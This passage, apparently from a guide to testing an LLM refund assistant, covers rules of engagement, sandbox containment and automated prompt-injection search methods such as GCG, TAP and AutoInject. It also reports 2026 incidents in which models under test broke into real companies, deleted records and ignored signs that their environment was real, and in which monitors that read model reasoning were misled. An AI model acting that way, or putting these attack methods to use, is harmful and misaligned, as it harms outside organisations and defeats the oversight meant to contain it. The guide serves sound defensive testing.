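The refusal did not make such research illegal. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that supported the exemption, thought section 1201 would not cover most of the activities in question, although it might cover certain prompts. The Librarian accepted the refusal and urged Congress to look at the wider issue. The same decision renewed an existing exemption for good-faith security research.

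That exemption looks likely to continue. According to the Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register announced on October 28, 2026 that she intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions would run until October 2030. For a commissioned test, the owner can more simply waive its own DMCA claims in the contract, as GitHub does in its safe harbor.

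In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, and researchers have long campaigned for a defence that covers good-faith work. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one in December 2025 for people who find and report vulnerabilities and observe certain safeguards. In February 2026 the opposition was still seeking a formal review of the need for a defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the government included reform of the act in its plans for a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign welcomed this in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, but will judge the bill by whether it contains a clear and workable defence. Until a defence becomes law, a tester in Britain should have written authorisation from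 whoever controls each system.

### Rules of engagement for the refund assistant

The shop and the tester can now write down what they have agreed. The tester will demonstrate the false approval once on the live system, do a longer run on a copy to measure the possible loss, and not attack the search tool.

The attacking tool runs only on the copy. If it finds an email that works there, a person may then send that email to the live assistant, so the live system receives a handful of messages instead of thousands. The figures below are choices for this example, and another shop would need its own.

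| Rule | Copy of the assistant | Live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Copied code, a database of invented customers, a local mail server, the payment provider's test service | The assistant, reached only by ordinary email |
| Who attacks | The attacking tool, while a named tester watches | A named tester, by hand |
| Accounts | Ten invented customers | One test customer with one $80 order, which the shop pays for and receives |
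| Permitted effects | Unauthorised refunds on invented orders, and disclosure of planted records | One unauthorised refund on the test order |
| Spending limits | $800 in test refunds and $500 in model fees | $80 |
| Rate limits | 100 emails an hour, 2,000 in total | 4 emails an hour, 10 in total |
| Hours | Monday to Thursday, 09:00 to 17:00 | One agreed Tuesday, 10:00 to 14:00 |

The remaining rules apply to both systems:

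1. Authorisation. The shop authorises the acts in the table on the agreed dates, waives its own terms of service for them and promises not to take legal action over them. The promise also covers honest mistakes that the tester reports at once. The shop may withdraw permission at any time in writing.
2. Other companies. The written consents of the model provider, the payment provider and the ticket vendor form an annex. If a consent is missing, the tester leaves that company's system alone.
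3. Forbidden data. The tester may not try to obtain real customers' records, staff messages, passwords or access keys. If any appear anyway, the tester stops, notes the time and the record's number, and tells the shop within 30 minutes. The tester deletes the contents as soon as the shop confirms that it knows whose data appeared.
4. Contacts. The shop names two people who can switch off the assistant, and the tester names one who can stop the attacking tool. All three answer their phones during testing hours.
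5. Stop conditions. The tester stops if the live refund goes through or any limit in the table runs out. The tester also stops if money moves on another order, an email reaches an outside address, a test message reaches a member of staff, the live assistant slows down for customers, or a provider complains or suspends an account. Any contact can order a stop without giving a reason. If the tester reports a problem and nobody at the shop answers within 15 minutes, that counts as an order to stop. Testing resumes only when both sides agree in writing.
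6. Clean-up. The tester lists every account, message and refund that the test created. The shop reverses the live refund and deletes the test email thread, so that the planted approval cannot influence a later reply.
7. Evidence. The tester keeps the attack emails, tool calls, replies and ledger entries in encrypted storage. The tester deletes them 30 days after the shop has retested its repair, or 180 days after delivering the report if that comes sooner, and confirms the deletion in writing.
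8. Reporting. The tester reports only to the shop. The two sides agree separately on any report to a vendor and on publication.

The limit for the copy is 2,000 emails because a low limit could end the search too early. A limit of 100 would have cut off the automated session in Mulla and colleagues' data that needed more than 600 attempts. The limit for the live system is ten because the tester already has a promising email by then and only needs to allow for a few refusals.

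On the copy, the $800 limit is the loss the shop wants to measure, and would let the tool collect ten $80 refunds before it stops. The $500 limit applies to what the tool can spend on its model, because every failed attempt would otherwise keep adding to the bill.

Rule 3 departs slightly from the published policies. The researcher commitments that Longpre and colleagues drafted require anyone who comes across other people's data to stop, report it and delete every copy. Immediate deletion protects privacy, but it could leave the shop unable to work out whose file the tester saw, and the shop may have a legal duty to tell that customer. A record number and a time are usually enough to identify the customer, so nobody has to keep the address or order history.

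The deletion rule must also cover copies that the tester does not hold. If the attacking tool uses an outside model, it sends the assistant's replies to that model's provider, which may store them for its own purposes. Before the test begins, the tester should find out how long the provider keeps them, and choose another provider if that is longer than the shop will accept.

A program will not follow written limits unless it is set up to, so the tester must also build them into the test environment. The agreement will not cover every situation. If a test shows that the forged staff message works because of a fault on the ticket vendor's servers, the tester should record what happened and go no further. Investigating the fault requires the vendor's consent and a written amendment, even if the vendor would probably be glad to know about it.

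## Preparing the test and containing the attacking tool

Under the rules of engagement, the attacking tool may run only on a copy of the refund assistant. Someone has to build that copy, cut it off from the live business and turn the written limits into technical ones. Mistakes at this stage can cause damage outside the test. In 2026, several AI companies found that models under test had attacked real organisations, mostly because the test environments had internet access that nobody knew about.

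### Live system, copy or simulation

Testers can attack the live system, a staging copy or a simulated environment. A staging copy runs separately with the same code and settings but uses invented data. In a simulated environment, other programs imitate the systems around the model.

| | Live system | Staging copy | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | Everything | The application's code, settings and model | Usually only the model |
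| What it can show about the refund assistant | Whether a refund goes through in practice | How an email leads to an entry in the ledger, and whether the refund repeats | Which emails make the model call the refund tool |
| What it can miss | Attacks that rarely succeed, since the tester can make only a few attempts | The effect of any difference from the live system, such as a missing fraud filter | Faults in the ticket system, the refund tool or the payment provider |
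| Possible harm | Lost money, exposed records, wrong messages to customers | Little, unless a live key or connection remains | Little, unless the machine can reach the internet |

A second language model can simulate the tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes experiments in which a model attacked computers that existed only in another model's replies. Such an attack harms nobody, but because no real system is involved, it shows only what the model would attempt.

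A model may also behave differently when its environment looks artificial. When Anthropic recreated a real incident in simulation, two of its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The refund assistant's model might likewise approve a refund for "Test Customer 1" that it would refuse for an order that looked ordinary.

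The tester could use a simulation to discard emails that have no chance of working, but should run most of the test on the copy. A simulation would contain the fault behind the forged staff message only if someone already knew about it and built it in.

Making a test more realistic can weaken its containment. Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That argument is reasonable for testing what a model could do to a whole company, but weak for testing the refund assistant, because an attacker only has to send an email.

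### Preparing the copy

The shop should invent its customers, orders and email threads. Deleting the names from real records is not enough, because an order history or the text of a complaint can still identify someone. The invented email addresses should use a domain that internet standards reserve for testing, such as one ending in .test, so that no message can reach a stranger. Irregular once checked a fictional company's name but missed a real domain that matched it. It now recommends repeating the check before every run, since people register new domains all the time.

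The Hacker News describes a test in which the security company Varonis gave an agent a mailbox full of synthetic business records. A single plain email got the agent to forward fake access keys and a fake customer list to an outside address. Varonis could let the agent complete the leak because the data didn't belong to any real person or company.

The copy also needs its own accounts. If an engineer duplicates the live assistant's configuration, the copy will include the live payment key and can pay out real money. The shop should issue new keys and confirm that the live systems reject them. Each invented customer should have a separate mailbox, so that the tester can see which customer received each message.

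Next, the shop plants its canaries. A canary is a harmless record or address whose appearance in the wrong place proves that data moved. The shop could put a unique delivery code in one customer's record and a different one in an old email thread. If either code turns up in a reply to someone else, the tester knows where the leak began. The attacking tool must not know the codes in advance, or it could write one into an email and the assistant might just repeat it. Canaries can also test the containment. If the shop leaves a fake password in the copy and someone later tries it on the live system, data has escaped from the copy.

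For the long search for a working email, the shop can replace the refund tool with a recording tool that the model can call in the same way. This tool only stores the order number and amount, then returns the usual confirmation. It must also reject amounts above $100, or it will record refunds that the real tool would have blocked. The local mail server similarly accepts every message and delivers none. A recording tool cannot settle the dispute over repeated refunds, because it would confirm a second refund even if the payment provider would have rejected it. For that run, the shop has to connect the provider's test service.

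The tester makes backups before the first attack and restores the copy after each attempt, so that a false approval planted by one email cannot help the next. In the run that measures the total loss, the approval has to stay in the thread, so the tester restores the copy only at the end. Backups are less useful on the live system. Restoring yesterday's database to undo one $80 refund would also erase every genuine order placed since then, so the shop should reverse that entry by hand. Restoring a backup also cannot recall an email that has already reached someone.

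The logs should cover every email, everything the assistant's model reads and writes, every tool call and every network connection. The network log belongs on a separate machine that neither the attacking tool nor the assistant can reach. The tester also needs a record of how the environment was set up for each run. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that buyers ask whether a tester could work out, three months later, which runs had used a faulty configuration.

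Someone has to read the logs and know whom to tell. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) recounts from OpenAI's own report that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May but did not escalate its significance. OpenAI disclosed a serious breach by its models in July.

The shop and the tester should try out the stop switch before they need it. If 40 of the attacking tool's emails are waiting in the ticket system when the tool stops, the assistant will still answer them and may issue refunds. The switch should therefore cut the tool's network connection, withdraw the assistant's keys and freeze the queue. To test it, the tester sends a batch of harmless emails, uses the switch halfway through and checks the logs for the time of the last action.

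The last preparation is to check that the target works. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target will often look for another way to complete the task. The shop cannot guarantee that an attack will succeed, since the assistant may resist them all, but it can check that the assistant answers email and that a legitimate refund goes through. It should also let the tool end a run by reporting failure. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic model broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

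### How models under test reached real organisations

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google happened in tests of what a model can do as an attacker, not in tests of an LLM application. In a typical exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden flag. Irregular built the test environments for all three AI companies.

Anthropic published its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. Its models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact the machines were online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. The models gained access to the real systems of three organisations:

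- Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. According to the company's later assessment, it also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
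- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs. Anthropic began the search two days later and found all three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. When it published, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything.

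In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. In September, after further experiments, it reported two faults in the models themselves, which had dismissed evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It also regretted relying on the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed.

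Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices. These include disabling internet access by default, checking the isolation before every evaluation, and stating in every prompt what the model may and may not attack.

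Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, the same day that Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* was published. Meta had probably known for about a week, since Irregular says it told all the affected AI companies in late July. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) summarises disclosures by Meta and the press that a misconfiguration by Irregular had left internet access open during a capture-the-flag test, and that the model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside organisation, which Meta did not name. An unnamed source told Mann that the model had also changed the organisation's internal systems. Meta said it was investigating. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

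Google's tests took place in May but became public only in September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the Gemini model entered protected systems at three real companies while working on an exercise about a fictional company. Google learned of this in July from a review by Irregular, according to UNN's *Google's AI independently infiltrated three external systems*, which cites NBC News. Google then had the three companies informed, notified the US authorities and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

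Google says that the model stopped each time after determining that the company was real, and that no damage resulted. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That reading is generous, because the model stopped only after it had entered the systems, when the checks that should have kept it out had already failed.

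Irregular attributes all its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, where each of the three incidents has a different fictional scenario. All three seem to have involved the open connection, but the name that matched a real domain played a part in only some. A critic quoted by The Record complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's account. In November, Irregular's chief executive said that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that the company fixed this the day it found out, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

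Nothing was confining the models in these cases, although some headlines said they had "escaped". In the July incident, by contrast, OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real people. ComplexDiscovery reports that these attempts failed and that AISI found no resulting harm.

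AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has resumed most of its work, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and redesigned tests.

### What carries over to application testing

A tool that attacks the refund assistant has a much narrower job than the models in these incidents. Those models had to break into a machine by any method they could find, and the companies ran them without the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The shop's tool only has to write emails and read the replies, so it needs no web browser or command line. Leaving those out removes most of the means the 2026 models used to reach strangers.

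The tester may also be using a commercial model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. Casar objected to a similar earlier claim because nobody outside the company could test it without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its records.

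An ordinary tester is most likely to repeat the mistakes in the setup. A copy of the refund assistant can easily have a forgotten connection to the outside, and a trial run may not reveal it. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a rehearsal of 100 runs would have had at least a 99 per cent chance of showing no incidents. The tester should therefore try to get through the barrier instead of waiting to see whether the tool does.

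### Why instructions are not enough

Telling the attacking tool what not to do helps to control it. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the model may treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise.

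But Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Switching to a newer model may reduce the risk, but testers cannot rely on the model alone.

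Instructions are weaker still if the agent can edit them. In an article on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, testers describe a consumer assistant whose safety rules were text files that its own account could change. When a control blocked the assistant, it looked for another way. This persistence is useful in an attacking tool, so its limits have to be kept where the tool cannot change them.

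Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of the top risks for LLM applications, gives similar advice about agents in general. In an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), he recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

### Four limits for the refund test

Four kinds of limit cover most of what could go wrong on the copy, and the last also protects the live system.

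The first is a list of allowed destinations. A firewall outside the test machines lets traffic through only to addresses on the list. The attacking tool needs to reach the copy's mail server and its own model provider. The copied assistant needs to reach the mail server, its model provider and the payment provider's test service. Before every run, the tester tries to reach an outside website and the live shop from inside the copy, and starts only if both attempts fail.

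The tester needs to check the model provider's features, because some providers offer web search or run code on their own servers. If the tester leaves these features on, the tool has internet access through an address that the firewall permits.

A short list of allowed addresses also makes monitoring easier. Irregular found that most existing monitors also flag the legitimate attacks in a test, so the one dangerous action is hard to pick out. With the list, the run stops if anything on the copy tries to connect to an unlisted address, and the firewall doesn't need to detect whether an email is malicious.

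The decision to stop should not depend on the tool's explanation of its actions. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

Restricted credentials limit the damage if the firewall fails, as OpenAI's barrier did. Anthropic asks its partners to keep the keys to the model outside the test environment. For the refund test, a small program on another machine can hold the model key and add it to each request, so the tool can use the model but cannot copy the key. The assistant's payment key should work only with the provider's test service, and its database key should open only the invented records. If all the keys expire at 17:00, the tool cannot carry on after the agreed hours, even if somebody forgets to switch it off.

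Caps on spending and requests need a program that keeps count and rejects anything over the limit. One program, placed between the attacking tool and the mail server, allows at most 100 emails an hour and 2,000 overall. Another, placed in front of the payment provider's test service, rejects any refund that would take the total above $800. Anthropic's incidents show why a tester should not trust a model to stay within sensible bounds. The research model scanned thousands of targets when it could not find its own, and Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed.

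The assistant's own model needs a separate cap, because 2,000 emails at three calls each add up to about 6,000 calls.

A person should approve any step that can't be undone. Few steps on the copy are irreversible, and someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless emails will soon stop reading them. The shop should require approval only for a few decisions, such as adding an address to the allowed list, raising a cap or sending an email to the live assistant.

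Before approving the live email, the approver should see its exact text, its recipient and the order it concerns. The tester then sends the approved text by hand and checks the ledger before sending another email. The test must not require staff to approve the refund itself, because it would then be measuring a safeguard that the live assistant doesn't have.

The shop can still block further refunds to the test customer after paying the first $80. This doesn't distort the result, because the live test needs only one refund.

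## How automated tools find a working attack

Once the copy is contained, the tester can start looking for an email that makes the refund assistant pay out wrongly. Most attacking tools work in a loop. The tool proposes an email, the copy processes it, a scoring program rates the result, and the tool uses the rating to write the next email. The loop ends when an attack works or the tool reaches a limit, such as the 2,000 emails in the rules of engagement.

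How the tool rates each attempt has a large effect on the search. Suppose the assistant ignores one email but answers another by looking up the order and asking for proof of return. Neither email produces a refund, so a yes-or-no check rates them the same. A finer score would show that the second came closer, and the tool could build on it. If working attacks are rare, a tool that learns only from successes may reach its limit before it learns anything.

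The tester can also give the automated tool more information than a real attacker would have. An outsider sees only the assistant's replies, but on the copy the automated tool can also see every tool call the assistant makes. This speeds up the search and may turn up attacks that an outsider would need much longer to find.

Attacking tools fall into five broad families:

| Family | Access it needs | What it tries to achieve | What it learns from | Main cost | Usual failure |
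|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | A way to send text and read replies | A reply that matches a known bad pattern | Nothing, because the texts stay the same | One pass through the list | Misses attacks that nobody has listed |
| Gradient search | The model's internal weights | A high probability of a chosen sentence | A calculation of which changes raise that probability | Hours on an expensive processor | Finds text that works only on closely related models |
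| Tree search | Permission to query the target repeatedly | A high score from a judge model | The score, the replies and the tool calls | Fees for an attacker, a judge and the target | The attacker model refuses, or the judge misleads it |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeated queries and a way to detect success | A high total reward | Successes, and comparisons between failures | Hundreds of queries per goal | Falls back on one pattern |
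| Agent that also probes the software | Whatever the tester grants, such as code and test accounts | The forbidden effect, by any route | Error messages, logs and database entries | Long runs and close supervision | Leaves the agreed scope |

### Fixed libraries

A typical library-based tool is garak, a free scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes its two main components. Probes send the model prompts, such as well-known jailbreaks or instructions in unusual encodings, and detectors check the replies for signs of failure. The scanner sends each prompt ten times by default and reports how often the model failed. At that setting, a list of 200 prompts would use up the refund test's allowance of 2,000 emails.

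Most of garak's probes test what a model writes, such as toxic text or the names of nonexistent software packages. They can show that an attack controlled the model's output, but not that it caused an unauthorised refund. To check for a refund, the tester would have to write an extra detector that reads the test copy's ledger.

Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT is now much more than a library. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists a scanner for repeatable checks, attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation, and connections for testing complete applications through a web interface or browser. Microsoft (2025) also built PyRIT into its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service for testing models and agents that was then in public preview. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026 with techniques taken from garak, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and Microsoft had released version 1.2.1 by early December. An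 owner should check which version a review of the toolkit covers. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which assesses it against threats such as tool misuse and memory poisoning, appeared in June, before version 1.0.0.

The third widely used tool, promptfoo, evaluates and attacks whole LLM applications. Its sale to OpenAI was announced in March 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI plans to build it into its own platform for business agents. The code remains free under an open-source licence, and Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting models from many providers, which a shop depends on if its assistant runs on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors.

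An owner can learn little about how thorough a test was from the product's name, because these products change quickly and even garak includes some adaptive probes. (One of them is a prototype that uses a small, old model and tries only to elicit toxic text.) The owner should ask whether the tool sent a fixed list of attacks or rewrote them based on the target's responses.

Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, 14 of which used automated optimisation. They found that researchers still test their defences mainly against fixed, hand-written templates, and warn that this creates a false sense of security.

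### The search as an optimisation problem

Hofer and colleagues describe the search mathematically. They write the model's whole input as

$$x = C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})$$

and the attacker's problem as

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_{\theta}\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

For the refund assistant, the symbols mean the following:

- $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is the text that the attacker cannot change, including the system prompt, the request to deal with the email and the descriptions of the tools.
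- $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the text that the attacker controls, here the body of the email.
- $C$ is the operation that inserts the attacker's text into the rest, as the ticket system does when it passes on the email.
- $y^{*}$ is the output that the attacker wants, such as a call to the refund tool with the right order number.
- $P_{\theta}$ is the probability that the model produces this output after reading the input. The $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that its developer set by training.
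- $\arg\max$ means "the choice that makes this as large as possible", so $x_{\text{adv}}^{*}$ is the best possible attack text.

An attacker who doesn't know exactly what the assistant will be doing needs a text that works in many situations. Hofer and colleagues call this a universal attack and add up the probabilities over $k$ examples:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_{\theta}\big(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

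Each example $i$ has its own fixed text and desired output, but the attack text is the same in every example. One example might be an email thread about a kettle and another a thread about a coat.

No tool can solve either problem by trying every text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>150</sup> texts of 30 tokens. Each family of tools has its own way of choosing the tiny fraction it tries.

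### Gradient search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with a string of arbitrary tokens and improves it by replacing one token at a time. It needs the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how each possible replacement would change the probability of the desired output. It then tests a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

Hofer and colleagues kept the attacker's instruction fixed and used GCG to choose 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. Each run had 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 candidates in total. The resulting attacks look mostly like gibberish around a readable instruction.

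The desired output in these runs was a sentence in which the agent agrees to do what the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues chose this over the exact tool call because a tool call is long and a small error makes it invalid, and a separate experiment confirmed that the sentence worked better. But GCG then optimises for the agent's agreement, while the attacker needs it to act, so an email could make the refund assistant very likely to announce a refund without making it issue one.

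Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, blame this mismatch for the limited success of methods borrowed from jailbreaking, where an agreeable reply is often most of what the attacker wants. The mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, since aiming directly at the tool call did even worse. The search also seems weak. When Hofer and colleagues proposed replacements at random instead of using the gradient, the attacks succeeded about 33 per cent of the time in two of their test domains, compared with about 25 per cent for standard GCG. Calculating the gradient, which requires access to the model's weights, therefore brought no visible benefit in those domains.

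The shop rents its model and cannot see the weights, so it could run GCG only on a model whose weights are public and then try the resulting attacks on the assistant.

### Tree search

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses language models to write and judge the attacks, so it needs no access to the target's weights. An attacker model writes several attack texts, and the tool runs each one against the target. A judge model then rates how far the target moved towards the attacker's goal on a scale from 1 to 10. The tool discards the weakest texts, and the attacker model revises the others based on their scores, the target's replies and any tool calls.

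Hofer and colleagues started with three texts. In each round they wrote three new versions of each remaining text and kept at most eight texts, and they stopped after five rounds. A complete search therefore tries roughly a hundred texts. At the refund test's limit of 100 emails an hour, a complete search would take about an hour if the tool sent each text once, and it would end sooner if the judge marked an attack as successful. On one model, only about half the attacks the judge approved had worked, so the tester needs a separate check for success.

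TAP's attacks are readable, unlike GCG's gibberish, so they can show the tester which kinds of argument work on the assistant. False claims of authority often worked on a small model at the first attempt. They mostly failed against GPT-5, where the successful attacks looked like ordinary documents or presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. A filter that searches for commanding language would probably catch the false claims of authority but miss the attacks that worked on GPT-5.

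The attacker model may refuse to take part. It sometimes gave no usable answer, wrote a refusal instead of an attack, or wrote an attack that warned the target not to trust it. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, such problems initially affected about 47 per cent of the final outputs, but this fell to about 23 per cent after the researchers revised the attacker's instructions and the scoring.

If the refund test finds nothing, the shop needs to know how many of those 2,000 emails were real attacks. If the attacker model refused to write 900 of them and the tool sent its refusals instead, at most 1,100 were attacks. The tester should therefore report the number of refusals separately, along with the name of the attacker model.

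### How GCG and TAP compare

Hofer and colleagues tested both methods in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters an injected instruction while carrying out a user's task. In each of four domains (office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging), they combined five user tasks with four attacker goals, for a total of 80 pairs. They attacked Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two small models with public weights, and GPT-5, then a leading commercial model. For each pair, they ran four separate searches and tried each resulting attack six times.

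On Qwen3-4B, the universal versions of TAP and GCG succeeded 45.2 and 24.1 per cent of the time. The rates were almost the same when the tools could tailor an attack to each task pair, at 44.6 and 23.0 per cent. TAP was also faster. A tailored search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG, and a universal search took 2.4 and 21.9 hours. Hofer and colleagues could not run TAP on Gemma3-4B for technical reasons, so the direct comparison covers only one small model.

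Success also depends on which model writes the attacks. These TAP results used GPT-5. With GPT-5-mini, TAP's universal attacks succeeded only 10.7 per cent of the time, well below GCG's rate. The success rate of its tailored attacks fell less, to 36.6 per cent. A cheap attacker model could therefore make the refund assistant look much safer than it is, especially if the tester wants a single email that works in many situations.

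TAP succeeded against GPT-5 less than 5 per cent of the time in both versions, although over repeated runs the universal version succeeded at least once on 30 per cent of the task pairs. The universal attacks were trained on three of the four domains and never worked against GPT-5 on the fourth, travel.

GPT-5 often resisted attacks by asking a question instead of acting. In AgentDojo, that usually ends the attack, because the attacker has planted a text and cannot answer. The refund assistant's question would go to the attacker, who sent the email. The shop should therefore let its testing tool answer the assistant's questions. Otherwise, it will record failures where an attacker might have succeeded with a second email.

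Success rates also varied widely between domains, so an average over the four is a poor forecast for any one application. Tailored TAP attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 67 per cent of the time in the Slack tasks, where even a plain instruction worked about a quarter of the time. The office tasks were the hardest to attack.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs and receives a reward for each, and its weights are adjusted to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Chen and colleagues used this method to build AutoInject, an attack tool that trains a small model to add up to 30 tokens to the end of a fixed, hand-written injection.

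The tool writes eight candidates at a time and calculates a reward for each:

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

The first term, $r^{\text{sec}}$, records whether the target carried out the attacker's goal. The second, $r^{\text{util}}$, records whether it also completed the user's original task, because a victim is less likely to notice an attack that leaves everything else working. The third, $r^{\text{pref}}$, is another language model's estimate of the probability that the candidate is more effective than the best one so far. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term.

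The third term is there because of how the tool learns. It judges candidate $i$ by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If all eight candidates fail in the same way, they get the same reward, so the tool can't rank them by reward alone. The comparison still separates them. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.8 at the start and lowered it to 0.1 by the middle of the run, so that real successes count for more once they appear.

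They tested how much each part contributes on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the small commercial model GPT-5-nano as the target. The complete tool succeeded on 36.6 per cent of task pairs. Without the comparisons the rate was 25.0 per cent, without the training 19.4 per cent, and without either 17.4 per cent. On an easier target, the stripped-down version succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time and the complete tool 97.7 per cent. The comparisons and training are therefore worth adding mainly when a simpler search rarely succeeds.

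Each task pair allows at most 260 queries. Running them took about an hour and a half, mostly spent waiting for the target to respond. The refund test's limit of 2,000 emails would cover seven complete runs.

Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject outperforms TAP, but their evidence is weak. On Qwen3-4B, they report success rates of 42.5 per cent for AutoInject and 36.6 per cent for TAP. The TAP figure matches what Hofer and colleagues obtained with the weaker attacker model. With GPT-5 as the attacker, Hofer and colleagues' tailored attacks reached 44.6 per cent. There is stronger evidence that AutoInject outperforms evolutionary search, which keeps and alters the most successful texts. The two methods performed about equally on small models, but on GPT-5-nano evolutionary search reached only 13.9 per cent with the same number of queries. However, the researchers tested their own reconstruction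 of somebody else's method and used a weaker model to write the changes than the original did.

### A defence that stopped the templates

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a freely available model trained to answer the legitimate request and ignore injected instructions. Chen and colleagues tested it on 32 of AgentDojo's hardest task pairs. Five of six well-known attack templates never worked, and the sixth worked once. AutoInject succeeded on 7 of the 32 pairs.

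The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 39 per cent. Even 11 per cent would matter to a company that handles thousands of emails. AutoInject built its attacks on a kind of hand-written text that had failed on all 32 pairs by itself, and adding up to 30 tokens made it succeed on some of them.

A shop using this model could have run a library with the same six templates, seen one success in 192 attempts and decided that its assistant was safe. That result would have been accurate for those six templates, but an attacker can use others. The result becomes more misleading if developers train their models on the published templates, because the library's attacks then succeed less often even if the model is no better at resisting new ones.

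Some of AutoInject's advantage may come from persistence, since it could make up to 260 attempts on each pair. Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of making more attempts from that of learning from them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, but they did on GPT-5-nano. On that model, the best template succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time, a search that made random changes with the same number of queries as AutoInject succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time, and AutoInject succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time. Both persistence and learning seem to help. A fixed library of templates has neither, so the shop should not treat a clean scan as evidence about an attacker who keeps trying.

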